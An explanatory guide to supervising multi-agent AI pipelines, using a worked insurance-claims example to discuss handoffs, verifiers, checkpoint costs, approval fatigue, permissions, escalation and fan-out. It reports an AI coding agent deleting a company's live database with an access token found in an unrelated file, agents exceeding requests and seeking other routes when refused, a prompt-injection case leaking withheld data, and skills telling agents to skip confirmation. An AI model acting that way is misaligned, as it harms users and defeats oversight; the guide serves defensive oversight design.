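| Inputs | Claim record, photographs, repair quotes, the insurer's price list |
| May | Read this claim's files; ask the customer for one more photograph |
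| May not | Decide on cover, promise the customer anything, change the claim record |
| Limit | 15 tool calls or five minutes |
| Done when | Every damaged item has a price and a source, and the prices add up to the total |
| If it cannot finish | Return the partial estimate and name what is missing |

The line that begins "Done when" deserves the most care. A program can test most of it, whereas nobody could test "produce an accurate estimate" at the time. Cemri and colleagues examined a small sample of runs from ChatDev and a similar framework, MetaGPT. They found that agents did not recognise when to stop in 10% to 11% of the failed runs and in none of the successful ones.

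Cemri and colleagues also tested clearer roles in ChatDev. The agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the customer's constraints. They rewrote the role descriptions so that only the more senior agent could close a discussion, spelled out who reported to whom, and told the testing agent to look for unusual cases specific to the task. With the same model, the success rate rose from 25% to 34.4%.

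The test set had only 32 tasks, so the gain amounts to 11 working programs instead of eight and could be due to chance. The researchers also changed several things at once, so it is unclear which part of the rewrite helped. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the same changes raised success only from 89.6% to 90.3%. Roles may matter less on exercises that the agents already solve about 90% of the time.

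### Writing the handoff

Suppose the damage-estimate agent has finished with the burst-pipe claim and sends the payment agent this message:

> Claim 2217: repair estimate €2,850. Ready for payment.

The message may be accurate, but it doesn't give the payment agent the source of the figure or explain what "ready" means. The damage agent has only priced the repair, yet a reader could easily conclude from the message that someone has checked the whole claim.

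A better handoff would contain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Result | €2,850 before the deductible |
| Source | Drying (€640) and plaster (€500) from the repair firm's quote; 18 m² of flooring at €95 per m² from the price list |
| Assumptions | The floor is laminate, and all of it needs replacing |
| Uncertainty | Floor area estimated from photographs at 15 to 20 m², which puts the total between €2,565 and €3,040 |
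| Not checked | Whether the policy covers the damage; whether the customer has claimed for this floor before |
| Conflicts | The photographs carry the date 27 February, but the claim record gives 9 March as the date of the damage |
| Request | Hold payment until someone has settled the date |

The conflict between the dates reveals the intake agent's mistake. The damage agent had no duty to check the date and could have priced the floor without mentioning it, but the form gives it a reason to report what it happened to see. The source field matters because agents rarely check one another's factual claims. If the handoff also links to the quote and the photographs, a verifier or a person can open them without searching.

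A program can reject a handoff form with an empty field but can't tell whether the entries are accurate, and an agent may learn to write "none" under conflicts as readily as people do. The uncertainty range is also the agent's own estimate. The insurer can later check it against final repair bills, and if many bills fall outside the stated ranges, the payment agent should give the ranges little weight.

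There is also evidence that a standard message format is not enough. HyperAgent, a framework for repairing software, gives its messages separate fields for background and instructions. In one run that Cemri and colleagues examined, an agent worked out a possible solution but never passed it to the agent in charge. They argue that such failures occur because agents misjudge what other agents need to know, which a message format alone does not fix. Named fields help when a planner has foreseen what the recipient will need, but in other cases the recipient needs access to the original evidence.

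### Choosing a verifier

The right verifier depends on what could be wrong. A program can confirm that the prices add up to €2,850 and that the date of damage falls within the policy period. It should take that date from the customer's message or the photographs, because the claim record may repeat any mistake the program is meant to catch. A person or another model needs to check how the first model read a vaguely worded clause, preferably a model that doesn't tend to make the same mistakes.

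A verifier also needs the power to send work back. ChatDev originally moved through design, coding and testing in one direction. Cemri and colleagues changed it to repeat the work until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program had satisfied all the reviews, up to a maximum number of rounds. Elsewhere they describe the change as a check against the task's overall objective. The chess program mentioned earlier compiled but would have failed that check. Success rose by 15.6 points, from 25% to 40.6%, or 13 of the 32 tasks. This gain is measured from the original system, so it is not in addition to the 9.4 points from clearer roles. Some of it may come from the extra rounds rather than the check.

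Adding a verifier does not always help. In a separate experiment on 200 mathematics problems, Cemri and colleagues replaced a pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the discussion. With GPT-4, the new team's accuracy was 85.5%, barely above the original pair's 84.75%. Giving the original pair clearer instructions, including a section on checking the answer, raised its accuracy to 89.75%. With GPT-4o, each change brought accuracy to about 89%. It makes sense to try better instructions first, since they cost much less than adding another agent.

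Clear roles do not make up for weak checks, however. MetaGPT, which relies heavily on written procedures for each role, had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev on the same programming tasks, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. ChatDev's separate review and testing phases may explain why it had fewer verification failures.

False alarms also matter in choosing a verifier. One that catches 90% of the insurer's 56 faulty claims but also rejects 10% of the 344 sound ones would send back about 85 claims a day, 34 of them sound. Reviewing all 85 at five minutes each would take a person about seven hours. A verifier that catches slightly fewer mistakes but rejects far fewer sound claims could leave the supervisor more time for difficult claims.

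### Approving the plan

Many agents can draft a plan and show it to a person before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers compared what happened when people took part in the planning, the execution, or both.

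Participants often improved the outcome by repairing weak plans and correcting errors during execution, but taking part did not make them better at judging when to trust the result. He et al. suggest that plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. In some tasks, people's edits made the plan worse. Taking part also required considerable mental effort and left participants less confident in their decisions.

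The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now a very old model. Current models write better plans, so people have less to repair, but the wrong plans probably also look more convincing. People may therefore still struggle, as the participants did, to tell a sound plan from a plausible one.

A plan for the insurer shows how easily this can happen:

> Read the customer's message and record the date. Check that the policy was in force on that date. Estimate the damage. Subtract the deductible and pay.

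The plan doesn't specify which date to record, which is enough to let the burst-pipe mistake through, but it reads well and a busy supervisor might approve it in seconds. A supervisor who works through the burst-pipe claim on paper, one step at a time, will have to ask which date to use. Reviewing a plan against a few awkward past cases takes longer than reading it for sense, but it gives the reviewer something definite to compare the plan with.

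Agents may not follow even a sound plan, although some of the developers interviewed by Microsoft's researchers treated the plan as a guarantee. A trial run is better evidence of what the agents will do. Anthropic started with about 20 test questions and found that this was enough in the early stages, when a change to the instructions might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%.

A trial of 20 cases is much less useful for finding rare mistakes. If 14% of the insurer's claims are faulty, the trial has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 2% are faulty, the chance falls to about one in three, and the insurer would need roughly 150 claims for a 95% chance. Someone must also recognise the fault, so the trial should include past claims whose correct outcome the insurer knows. The insurer should also repeat the trial after even a small change to an agent's instructions, because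 Anthropic found that small changes to its lead agent could unpredictably change how the other agents behaved.

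## Deciding where the pipeline must stop and ask a person

A trial run shows the supervisor roughly how often the agents make mistakes, but not which of tomorrow's 400 claims will go wrong, so the supervisor also decides in advance where the pipeline has to stop. A checkpoint is a planned stop where the pipeline waits for a person or an automatic test to approve the work. Permissions limit what each agent can access, whether or not anyone is watching. An escalation is an unplanned request for a person's decision during a run, triggered by a rule or by an agent's uncertainty. People also interrupt agents without being asked, but these interruptions can't be scheduled.

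### When a checkpoint pays

Suppose the payment agent makes a mistake on 3% of payments, a reviewer catches 80% of those mistakes, and each review costs €4 (five minutes at €48 an hour). Reviewing 100 payments costs €400. On average, three of them are wrong and the reviewer catches 2.4. If each mistake would have cost the insurer *L* euros, the reviews save 2.4 × *L* euros, so they save more than they cost when *L* is above about €167.

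In general, a checkpoint pays when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of an error, *s* the share of errors the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of one review. Reviewing a €1,200 payment saves €28.80 on average, about seven times what it costs. Reviewing a €100 payment saves €2.40, so the insurer does better to let it go.

These figures treat a wrong payment as a total loss. If the insurer usually recovers half the money, *L* is half the payment, and a review is worth its cost only for payments above €333. The cost of a review, *c*, should also include the cost of delaying sound payments by mistake. If reviewers delay 5% of sound payments and each delay costs €20 in extra work and complaints, *c* rises by about €1 and the threshold rises from €167 to €207.

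The value of *p* depends on how much the reviewer checks. Someone who only compares the transfer with the estimate will not notice the wrong date in the burst-pipe claim, because an agent three steps earlier made that mistake. The chance that at least one of the four agents up to and including payment made a mistake is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%. If checking all four takes four times as long and costs €16, the threshold is about €174, almost the same as before. But on a €1,200 payment, the wider review gains about €94 after its cost, compared with about €25 for the narrow one. The insurer should prefer the wider review when it has enough time, though often it won't.

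An automatic test costs a fraction of a cent per claim, so it is worth having even if it catches few errors. People should make the decisions that no program can, preferably just before an irreversible step. The insurer can correct a badly worded letter the next day, but it may never recover a transfer. Holding payments overnight would also lower *L*, because an error spotted in the afternoon would then cost almost nothing.

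The formula uses averages, so a one-in-1,000 chance of losing €1 million counts as no worse than a certain loss of €1,000. This is a weakness when a loss could be ruinous, and a small insurer should treat the €1 million risk as worse.

### Approval fatigue

The reviewer's 80% is the number most likely to be wrong, because it falls as the number of requests grows. After many harmless requests, people start to approve without reading. This approval fatigue can set in even with a single agent.

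Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in manual mode it asks the user before running most commands that could change something. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

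With *p* at 3% and *c* at €4, reviewers like these would raise the threshold steeply:

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | A review pays when the loss is above |
|---|---|
| 80% (the insurer's assumption) | €167 |
| 17% (early in a session) | €784 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | €980 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | €2,667 |

The insurer's reviewers may do better. The testers were not working on their own code and had little at stake, and spotting a dangerous command is a different task from spotting a wrong payment. A tired reviewer also spends less than the five minutes per request assumed in the table, because clicking "approve" takes seconds, so *c* falls too. The checkpoint then takes little time and catches few errors, but the company still believes that a person has looked at every payment. An insurer can estimate its own *s* by secretly adding old claims with known errors to the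 queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Twenty such claims give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

Hospitals have struggled with the same problem for much longer. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible causes: overload, when clinicians have too much work and too many alerts to sort through, and desensitisation, when the same alert keeps coming back. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits either cause. The difference matters because a supervisor would address overload by giving each reviewer less work, and desensitisation by removing the repeated alerts.

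Many users of coding agents remove the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

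A long record of approvals is poor evidence that someone trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with their work. Tools that turn repeated approvals into a standing permission would wrongly treat them as a sign of trust.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. This suggests that people still read requests that are substantial and infrequent. It doesn't prove that they judge plans well, since a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

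### What an approval request should show

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still approve the wrong thing if it leaves out information needed to judge it. Suppose a company tells an agent to send its auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and some steps later it asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the invoice data the company wanted to withhold.

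In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used cases like this to test four kinds of approval request. They assigned 80 volunteers to the four versions, and each judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
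| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The version in the last row followed four principles. It quoted the user's original restriction word for word. It took the exact action from a trusted record rather than from the agent's description. It stated in one sentence what the action would do, given what had already happened. It linked that sentence to the evidence so that the reviewer could check it and see any gaps.

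Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it added a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening, so this gain may not be real. Reviewers who saw more also turned down slightly more legitimate requests. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they did no better than with the log when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Half of all requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would keep reviewers alert, whereas an insurer's reviewer might see one bad payment in 30.

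People also took about twice as long to judge the better requests as the short description. A supervisor can manage that for a few dozen decisions a day but not hundreds, and so needs ways to prevent damage that don't involve asking a person.

### Permissions and the PocketOS deletion

Limiting an agent's permissions works no matter how tired the reviewer is. In the formula, it caps *L*. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent without such a limit deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments.

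According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test copy where mistakes shouldn't reach customers, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. The founder, Jer Crane, said in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* that the deletion took nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of people who had come to collect their cars.

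Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account of why nothing stopped the agent. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent through the API deleted the volume at once. The request also spread to the backups and made them appear unavailable.

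Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, and Crane confirmed on 27 April that the company had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) then announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API. Another customer had already asked in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) for any backup from before the evening of 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

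Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but they did not prevent the deletion. The agent later wrote an apology listing the principles it had violated. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because language models readily apologize when asked to explain a disaster. The record of its requests is more useful. A token limited to the staging environment would have made the deletion impossible, and the 48-hour delay would have made it a minor problem. If the same request could not have affected the backups, Crane would not have had to start rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

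A checkpoint would have been harder to get right. Few people planning a routine job in a test environment would think to require approval for deleting the live database. A rule requiring approval for every deletion would have stopped this one, but only if the reviewer had read the request and understood what the volume contained.

The insurer can apply the same reasoning to the payment agent. The payment system, not the agent's instructions, should restrict transfers to the bank account named in the contract and to €5,000 each. If 360 payments a day average €1,000, the insurer pays out about €45,000 an hour. An hourly limit of €60,000 would rarely block legitimate payments, and it would limit the losses from a malfunctioning agent until somebody noticed. The intake agent needs no access to money.

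Writing such rules in advance is harder than it sounds. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent's actions, using 113 participants with no professional software background. Some approved actions one at a time. Others left the decisions to an automatic reviewer. The rest set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Everyone then supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

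The people with standing rules were the worst at blocking excessive actions. Their block rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually, and 14.5 points lower than the automatic reviewer's. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted. They saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time they spent writing rules.

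Setting a permission to "ask" is less cautious than it seems, because it only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be busier. The insurer should use "never" for anything an agent's role doesn't require, "allow" for what is easy to undo, and "ask" for the few cases in between. Permissions still won't prevent every problem. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents did more than requested while staying within their permissions. Agents also tend to look for another route when someone refuses a request, as the PocketOS agent did when it looked for another token.

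### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a second model do most of the approving. It released this "auto mode" for Claude Code as a research preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default on most plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Users were accepting 93% of permission prompts at the time.

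Auto mode skips review for reading files, which changes nothing, and for edits inside the project folder, which are easy to inspect and undo because programmers normally keep a history of earlier versions. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

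The second pass makes the classifier block far fewer harmless actions. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both passes together blocked 0.4%. But the second pass also makes the classifier miss more overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user has authorised. Of 52 real cases Anthropic collected, the full system missed 17%, or about nine, compared with 6.6% for the first pass alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

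In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the shared history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

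Handoffs need special care because an agent that is given work by another agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts. It checks again when the results come back, because something the second agent read may have hijacked it. If the second check finds a problem, the classifier adds a warning to the results but still passes them on. The insurer faces the same risk with the damage agent's "ready for payment" message.

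The original version stopped and asked a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and the run ended if nobody was available. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, states by contrast that in unattended runs the blocked action does not go ahead but the agent keeps working. A supervisor who runs a pipeline overnight should not count on repeated blocks to end it. The documentation also warns that a restriction typed into the conversation can disappear when the system shortens a long session to save space. A formal rule stays in force, and an "ask" rule still brings up a prompt in auto mode.

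Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode "is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it still advised users to personally review important changes to live systems. By then Anthropic also had evidence that careful review is uncommon. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Auto mode stopped 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that auto mode had allowed.

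Anthropic was testing its own product, and it concedes in the March account that someone who actually checks every action may be worse off with the classifier. Its data from everyday use also favour auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

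OpenAI independently reached a similar design. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area and needed no approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and the other three went to a person. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases of overeager behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

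Neither system would check whether €2,850 is the right price for a floor. They look for dangerous or unauthorised actions, and slightly overpaying the right customer is neither. But the insurer could still put an automatic check first, which would change which payments are worth a person's time. If a program catches 80% of payment errors before the reviewer sees them, *p* falls from 3% to 0.6% and the threshold rises from €167 to €833. It may rise further, because the remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

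### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Some checkpoints depend entirely on a written instruction to stop, and another instruction can remove them. Many agents now load skills, reusable packages of instructions that people share and copy. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from public software repositories. About one in 17 contained at least one instruction that reduced human control, such as an instruction to proceed without confirmation or to keep going where the agent would otherwise stop. About 70% of these instructions had no condition limiting where they applied, such as "only in tests".

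Most instructions that weaken oversight seem to be written for convenience rather than as attacks. Someone tired of confirming a harmless step writes a line to skip the confirmation, then shares the file with people whose work is riskier. A few widely copied skills account for much of the total, and people who adopt a skill rarely change its oversight instructions. Instructions that strengthen oversight were more common, appearing in about one skill in six.

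Security scanners offer limited help because they look for malicious content. The better of the two that Sanko and Tian tested found 46% of the instructions that loosen oversight, and about a quarter of its warnings flagged instructions that protect it. The study measured what the files contain, so it doesn't show how often agents obey them or whether harm follows.

The insurer should enforce important checkpoints in its orchestrator, which is an ordinary program, rather than rely on the agents to stop and ask. If the orchestrator releases a transfer above the threshold only after a named person has approved it, nothing written in a skill can change that. Someone should still read any skill before the agents use it, since an agent that has learned not to ask may also stop raising doubts.

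### When an agent should escalate

A checkpoint stops every claim of a certain kind. Escalation is for claims that turn out to be unusual, and the supervisor has to write down what triggers it.

| Trigger | A rule for the insurer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The range of the repair estimate is wider than €500 | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Disagreement | Two agents, or an agent and a document, give different facts | Agents built on the same model make the same mistake |
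| An irreversible act | The customer asks for payment to a new bank account | Nobody thought to put the act on the list |
| Spending | A payment exceeds €5,000 | Many small errors stay below the limit |
| Novelty | The insurer has handled fewer than 20 claims of this kind | The agent files an unfamiliar case under a familiar heading |

One trigger can sometimes catch a claim that another misses. The repair estimate for claim 2217, the burst pipe, had a range of €475, so the uncertainty rule would not have stopped the claim, but the disagreement rule would have, because the dates conflicted.

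Letting the agents decide when to ask would be simpler. Overman and Bayati (2025) studied that arrangement mathematically in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the original action goes ahead.

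Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting more independently does not leave the person worse off. The main condition is that a single shared measure reflects whatever either side gains by changing its own behaviour. Asking must also be a burden for the agent. Designers can try to create these conditions by rewarding both sides together, with penalties for unsafe acts and small penalties for each request and each review. In a simulated grid, an agent trained this way learned to ask near danger and act alone elsewhere.

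The result depends on the designer getting the penalties right, and in the more realistic tests a language model played the human. The most useful lesson for a supervisor is that oversight that relies on the agent to ask fails if the agent doesn't ask or the person has stopped paying attention. That is a good reason to have an ordinary program apply as many of the triggers as possible and to treat the agents' own doubts as an extra.

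An escalation should contain everything that a good approval request does, plus the decision the person has to make and what will happen in the meantime. With a deductible of €300, the request for claim 2217 might read:

> Claim 2217: did the pipe burst before the policy began on 1 March? The claim record gives 9 March as the date of the damage, but the customer's message and the photographs give 27 February. [Links to the message and photographs] If the pipe burst on 27 February, this policy does not cover the damage. Paying would send €2,550 to the customer today, and the insurer might not get it back. We have not checked whether the customer had an earlier policy with us. You can decline the claim, ask the customer about the date, or pay. The payment stays on hold until someone answers.

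The request doesn't recommend an option. A recommendation would save time, but a tired reviewer might simply accept it. Hossain and colleagues also designed their requests to describe the consequence without giving a verdict. The last line matters when everyone has gone home, because if silence counted as approval, actions that need a person's approval would go ahead with nobody there to review them.

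Timing affects whether anyone reads the request. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason. One said doctors would much prefer a single alert once all the blood tests were back. The insurer could likewise wait until both repair quotes have arrived and ask about them together.

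### How many escalations one person can handle

If each escalation takes nine minutes, 40 of them take six hours of an eight-hour day. The insurer's agents produce about 56 faulty claims a day, so even if the triggers escalated every faulty claim and no others, reviewing them would take eight hours and 24 minutes. A supervisor who did nothing else would fall 24 minutes further behind each day and have about 13 claims waiting after a five-day week.

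Real triggers also stop sound claims. Suppose the supervisor can take 40 escalations and the triggers catch 60% of the faulty claims, which is about 34. That leaves room for only six of the day's 344 sound claims, so the triggers must stop fewer than 2% of them. A rule that seems sensible by itself, such as escalating every claim with a blurred photograph, could easily use up that allowance.

An average of 40 escalations a day leaves some room for busy days. If escalations arrive independently of one another, they will exceed 53, the most that fit into eight hours, on about one day in 50, compared with about three days in ten at an average of 50. Escalations won't be independent after a storm that damages 100 roofs in one night, so the supervisor needs a plan for that, such as a second reviewer on call or a slower intake of claims.

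The easiest way to free up time is to answer recurring questions in the agents' instructions. If 12 of the 40 escalations are about which date counts as the date of the damage, one clear sentence in the intake agent's instructions could save 108 minutes a day. The supervisor should test that sentence on past claims first, because if the rule is wrong, the agent will repeat the same mistake without escalating it.

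After handling forty escalations, the supervisor has two hours left for everything else, including the reviews at planned checkpoints. That is enough time to review at most 24 payments at five minutes each. If 150 payments a day are above the €167 threshold, reviewing them all would take twelve and a half hours. The supervisor can start with the largest, but by the insurer's formula the other 126 are also worth reviewing, so the insurer is losing money by not paying someone to review them.

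## Watching several agents at once

The insurer's supervisor spends six hours a day on 40 escalations. If the company wants the same person to run a second pipeline, such as one for car claims, it needs to know how much attention they have left. Robotics researchers worked out a simple formula for this more than 20 years ago.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagined a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. It travels in whatever direction a person sets and stops when it meets an obstacle, and until then the person is free to do something else. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably well without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then spends on it, and most of that is thinking, not pressing buttons. The number of robots one person can operate at once is the fan-out:

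fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an AI agent runs alone for 12 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention. It takes up four of every 16 minutes, or a quarter of the supervisor's time, so one person can supervise four such agents. The formula gives the same answer, 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4, where the 1 is the agent that has the supervisor's attention while the others run.

If the supervisor also needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, interaction time rises to six minutes and the fan-out falls to 12 ÷ 6 + 1, or three.

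A person can manage more agents if each one runs longer on its own or needs shorter interactions, but these goals can conflict. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run by itself for a long time, but writing the orders would take so much effort that the person gains nothing. Writing a three-page specification for a ten-minute job has the same drawback. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues likewise consider a robot's autonomy and interface design together when they ask how many robots a person can manage.

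An agent can also run for longer than anyone should leave it unattended. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, bases its version of the formula on activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. The insurer's payment agent could send transfers all day without a new command, but at €45,000 an hour it pays out €9,000 in 12 minutes. The supervisor should consider that amount when choosing the agent's neglect time.

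The formula measures demands on the supervisor's attention, so the number of agents in a pipeline matters less than how often they escalate. The insurer could run 20 copies of each agent on the same 400 claims and would still get about 40 escalations. That is one every 12 minutes, and each takes nine minutes to answer, so the supervisor has three minutes free between them. The fan-out is 3 ÷ 9 + 1, or about 1.3 pipelines. The car claims therefore need another supervisor, unless the first pipeline escalates far less often.

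### Why the practical limit is lower

A fan-out of four assumes that the agents ask for attention in perfect rotation. Real requests arrive at awkward times. The table shows what happens if running times and attention times vary randomly around their averages of 12 and four minutes. (The figures assume an exponential distribution, a common simplification in the mathematics of queues.)

| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention | Requests answered per hour |
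|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 1.0 minutes | 7.1 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.4 minutes | 9.8 |
| 4 | 79% | 4.2 minutes | 11.9 |
| 5 | 89% | 6.5 minutes | 13.3 |
| 6 | 95% | 9.3 minutes | 14.2 |

Four agents taking perfectly regular turns would get 15 answers an hour without waiting. With random timing they get about 12, even though the supervisor is idle for a fifth of the time. A sixth agent adds less than one answer an hour and leaves the supervisor almost no spare time for anything unexpected.

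The two minutes spent recovering context matter more than they seem to in the formula. If each request takes six minutes instead of four, four agents get only about nine answers an hour, fewer than three agents get when each request takes four. A company might get more from its supervisors by spending money on good notes than on another agent.

Olsen and Goodrich also point out that interaction time changes with the number of robots. A person has to remember what each robot is doing and what it can do, and working memory is limited. Sometimes the task limits how many robots are useful. Sending a third robot after two targets is pointless, and too many robots in one corner get in each other's way, much as agents do when they edit the same file.

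A more serious problem is that measuring neglect time requires knowing when an agent has stopped being effective. A robot speeding towards its target can seem to be doing well even as it heads into a dead end. An intake agent that records the wrong date on every claim also looks productive, and its neglect time will seem long because nobody has noticed a reason to interrupt. Trust also distorts the measurement, since a person who distrusts a robot steps in sooner.

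*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a model that accounts for the human operator and predicts fan-out more accurately than the versions based on neglect time. The simple formula is still useful as an upper limit when planning how many agents one person will supervise.

### Mental fatigue

The formula also allots the same four minutes of equally good attention to a request whether it arrives at nine in the morning or five in the afternoon. There is little evidence about how supervising AI tires people, but Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies and asked about it directly. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, reported the results in March 2026.

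The survey asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of those who used AI at work said yes. Those who said yes described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* reports rates of 25.9% in marketing, 17.8% in engineering and 16.7% in finance.

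Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that workers whose use of AI needed a lot of oversight spent 14% more mental effort at work, and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People with up to three AI tools said their productivity had risen, while those with four or more reported much lower productivity. Among workers with "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. Workers with "brain fry" also reported making more minor and major mistakes, according to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*.

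BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a short summary on the firm's website, suggests that AI tools "may be causing the mental exhaustion". The survey can't establish this because it questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether the AI use or the exhaustion came first. Oversight may well exhaust people, but companies may also give the most AI to staff who already have the heaviest workloads. Bedard told Axios that the researchers had first noticed the problem among high performers. Someone who is tired or about to resign for other reasons may also rate every part of the job as more demanding.

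The question's wording also makes the results harder to interpret, because it asks people to judge whether AI caused their fatigue. It also asks whether this has "ever" happened, so a "yes" could mean one bad afternoon or a chronic problem. Productivity and mistakes are self-reported too. The drop at four tools may not apply to four agents, since a person can run ten agents from one tool.

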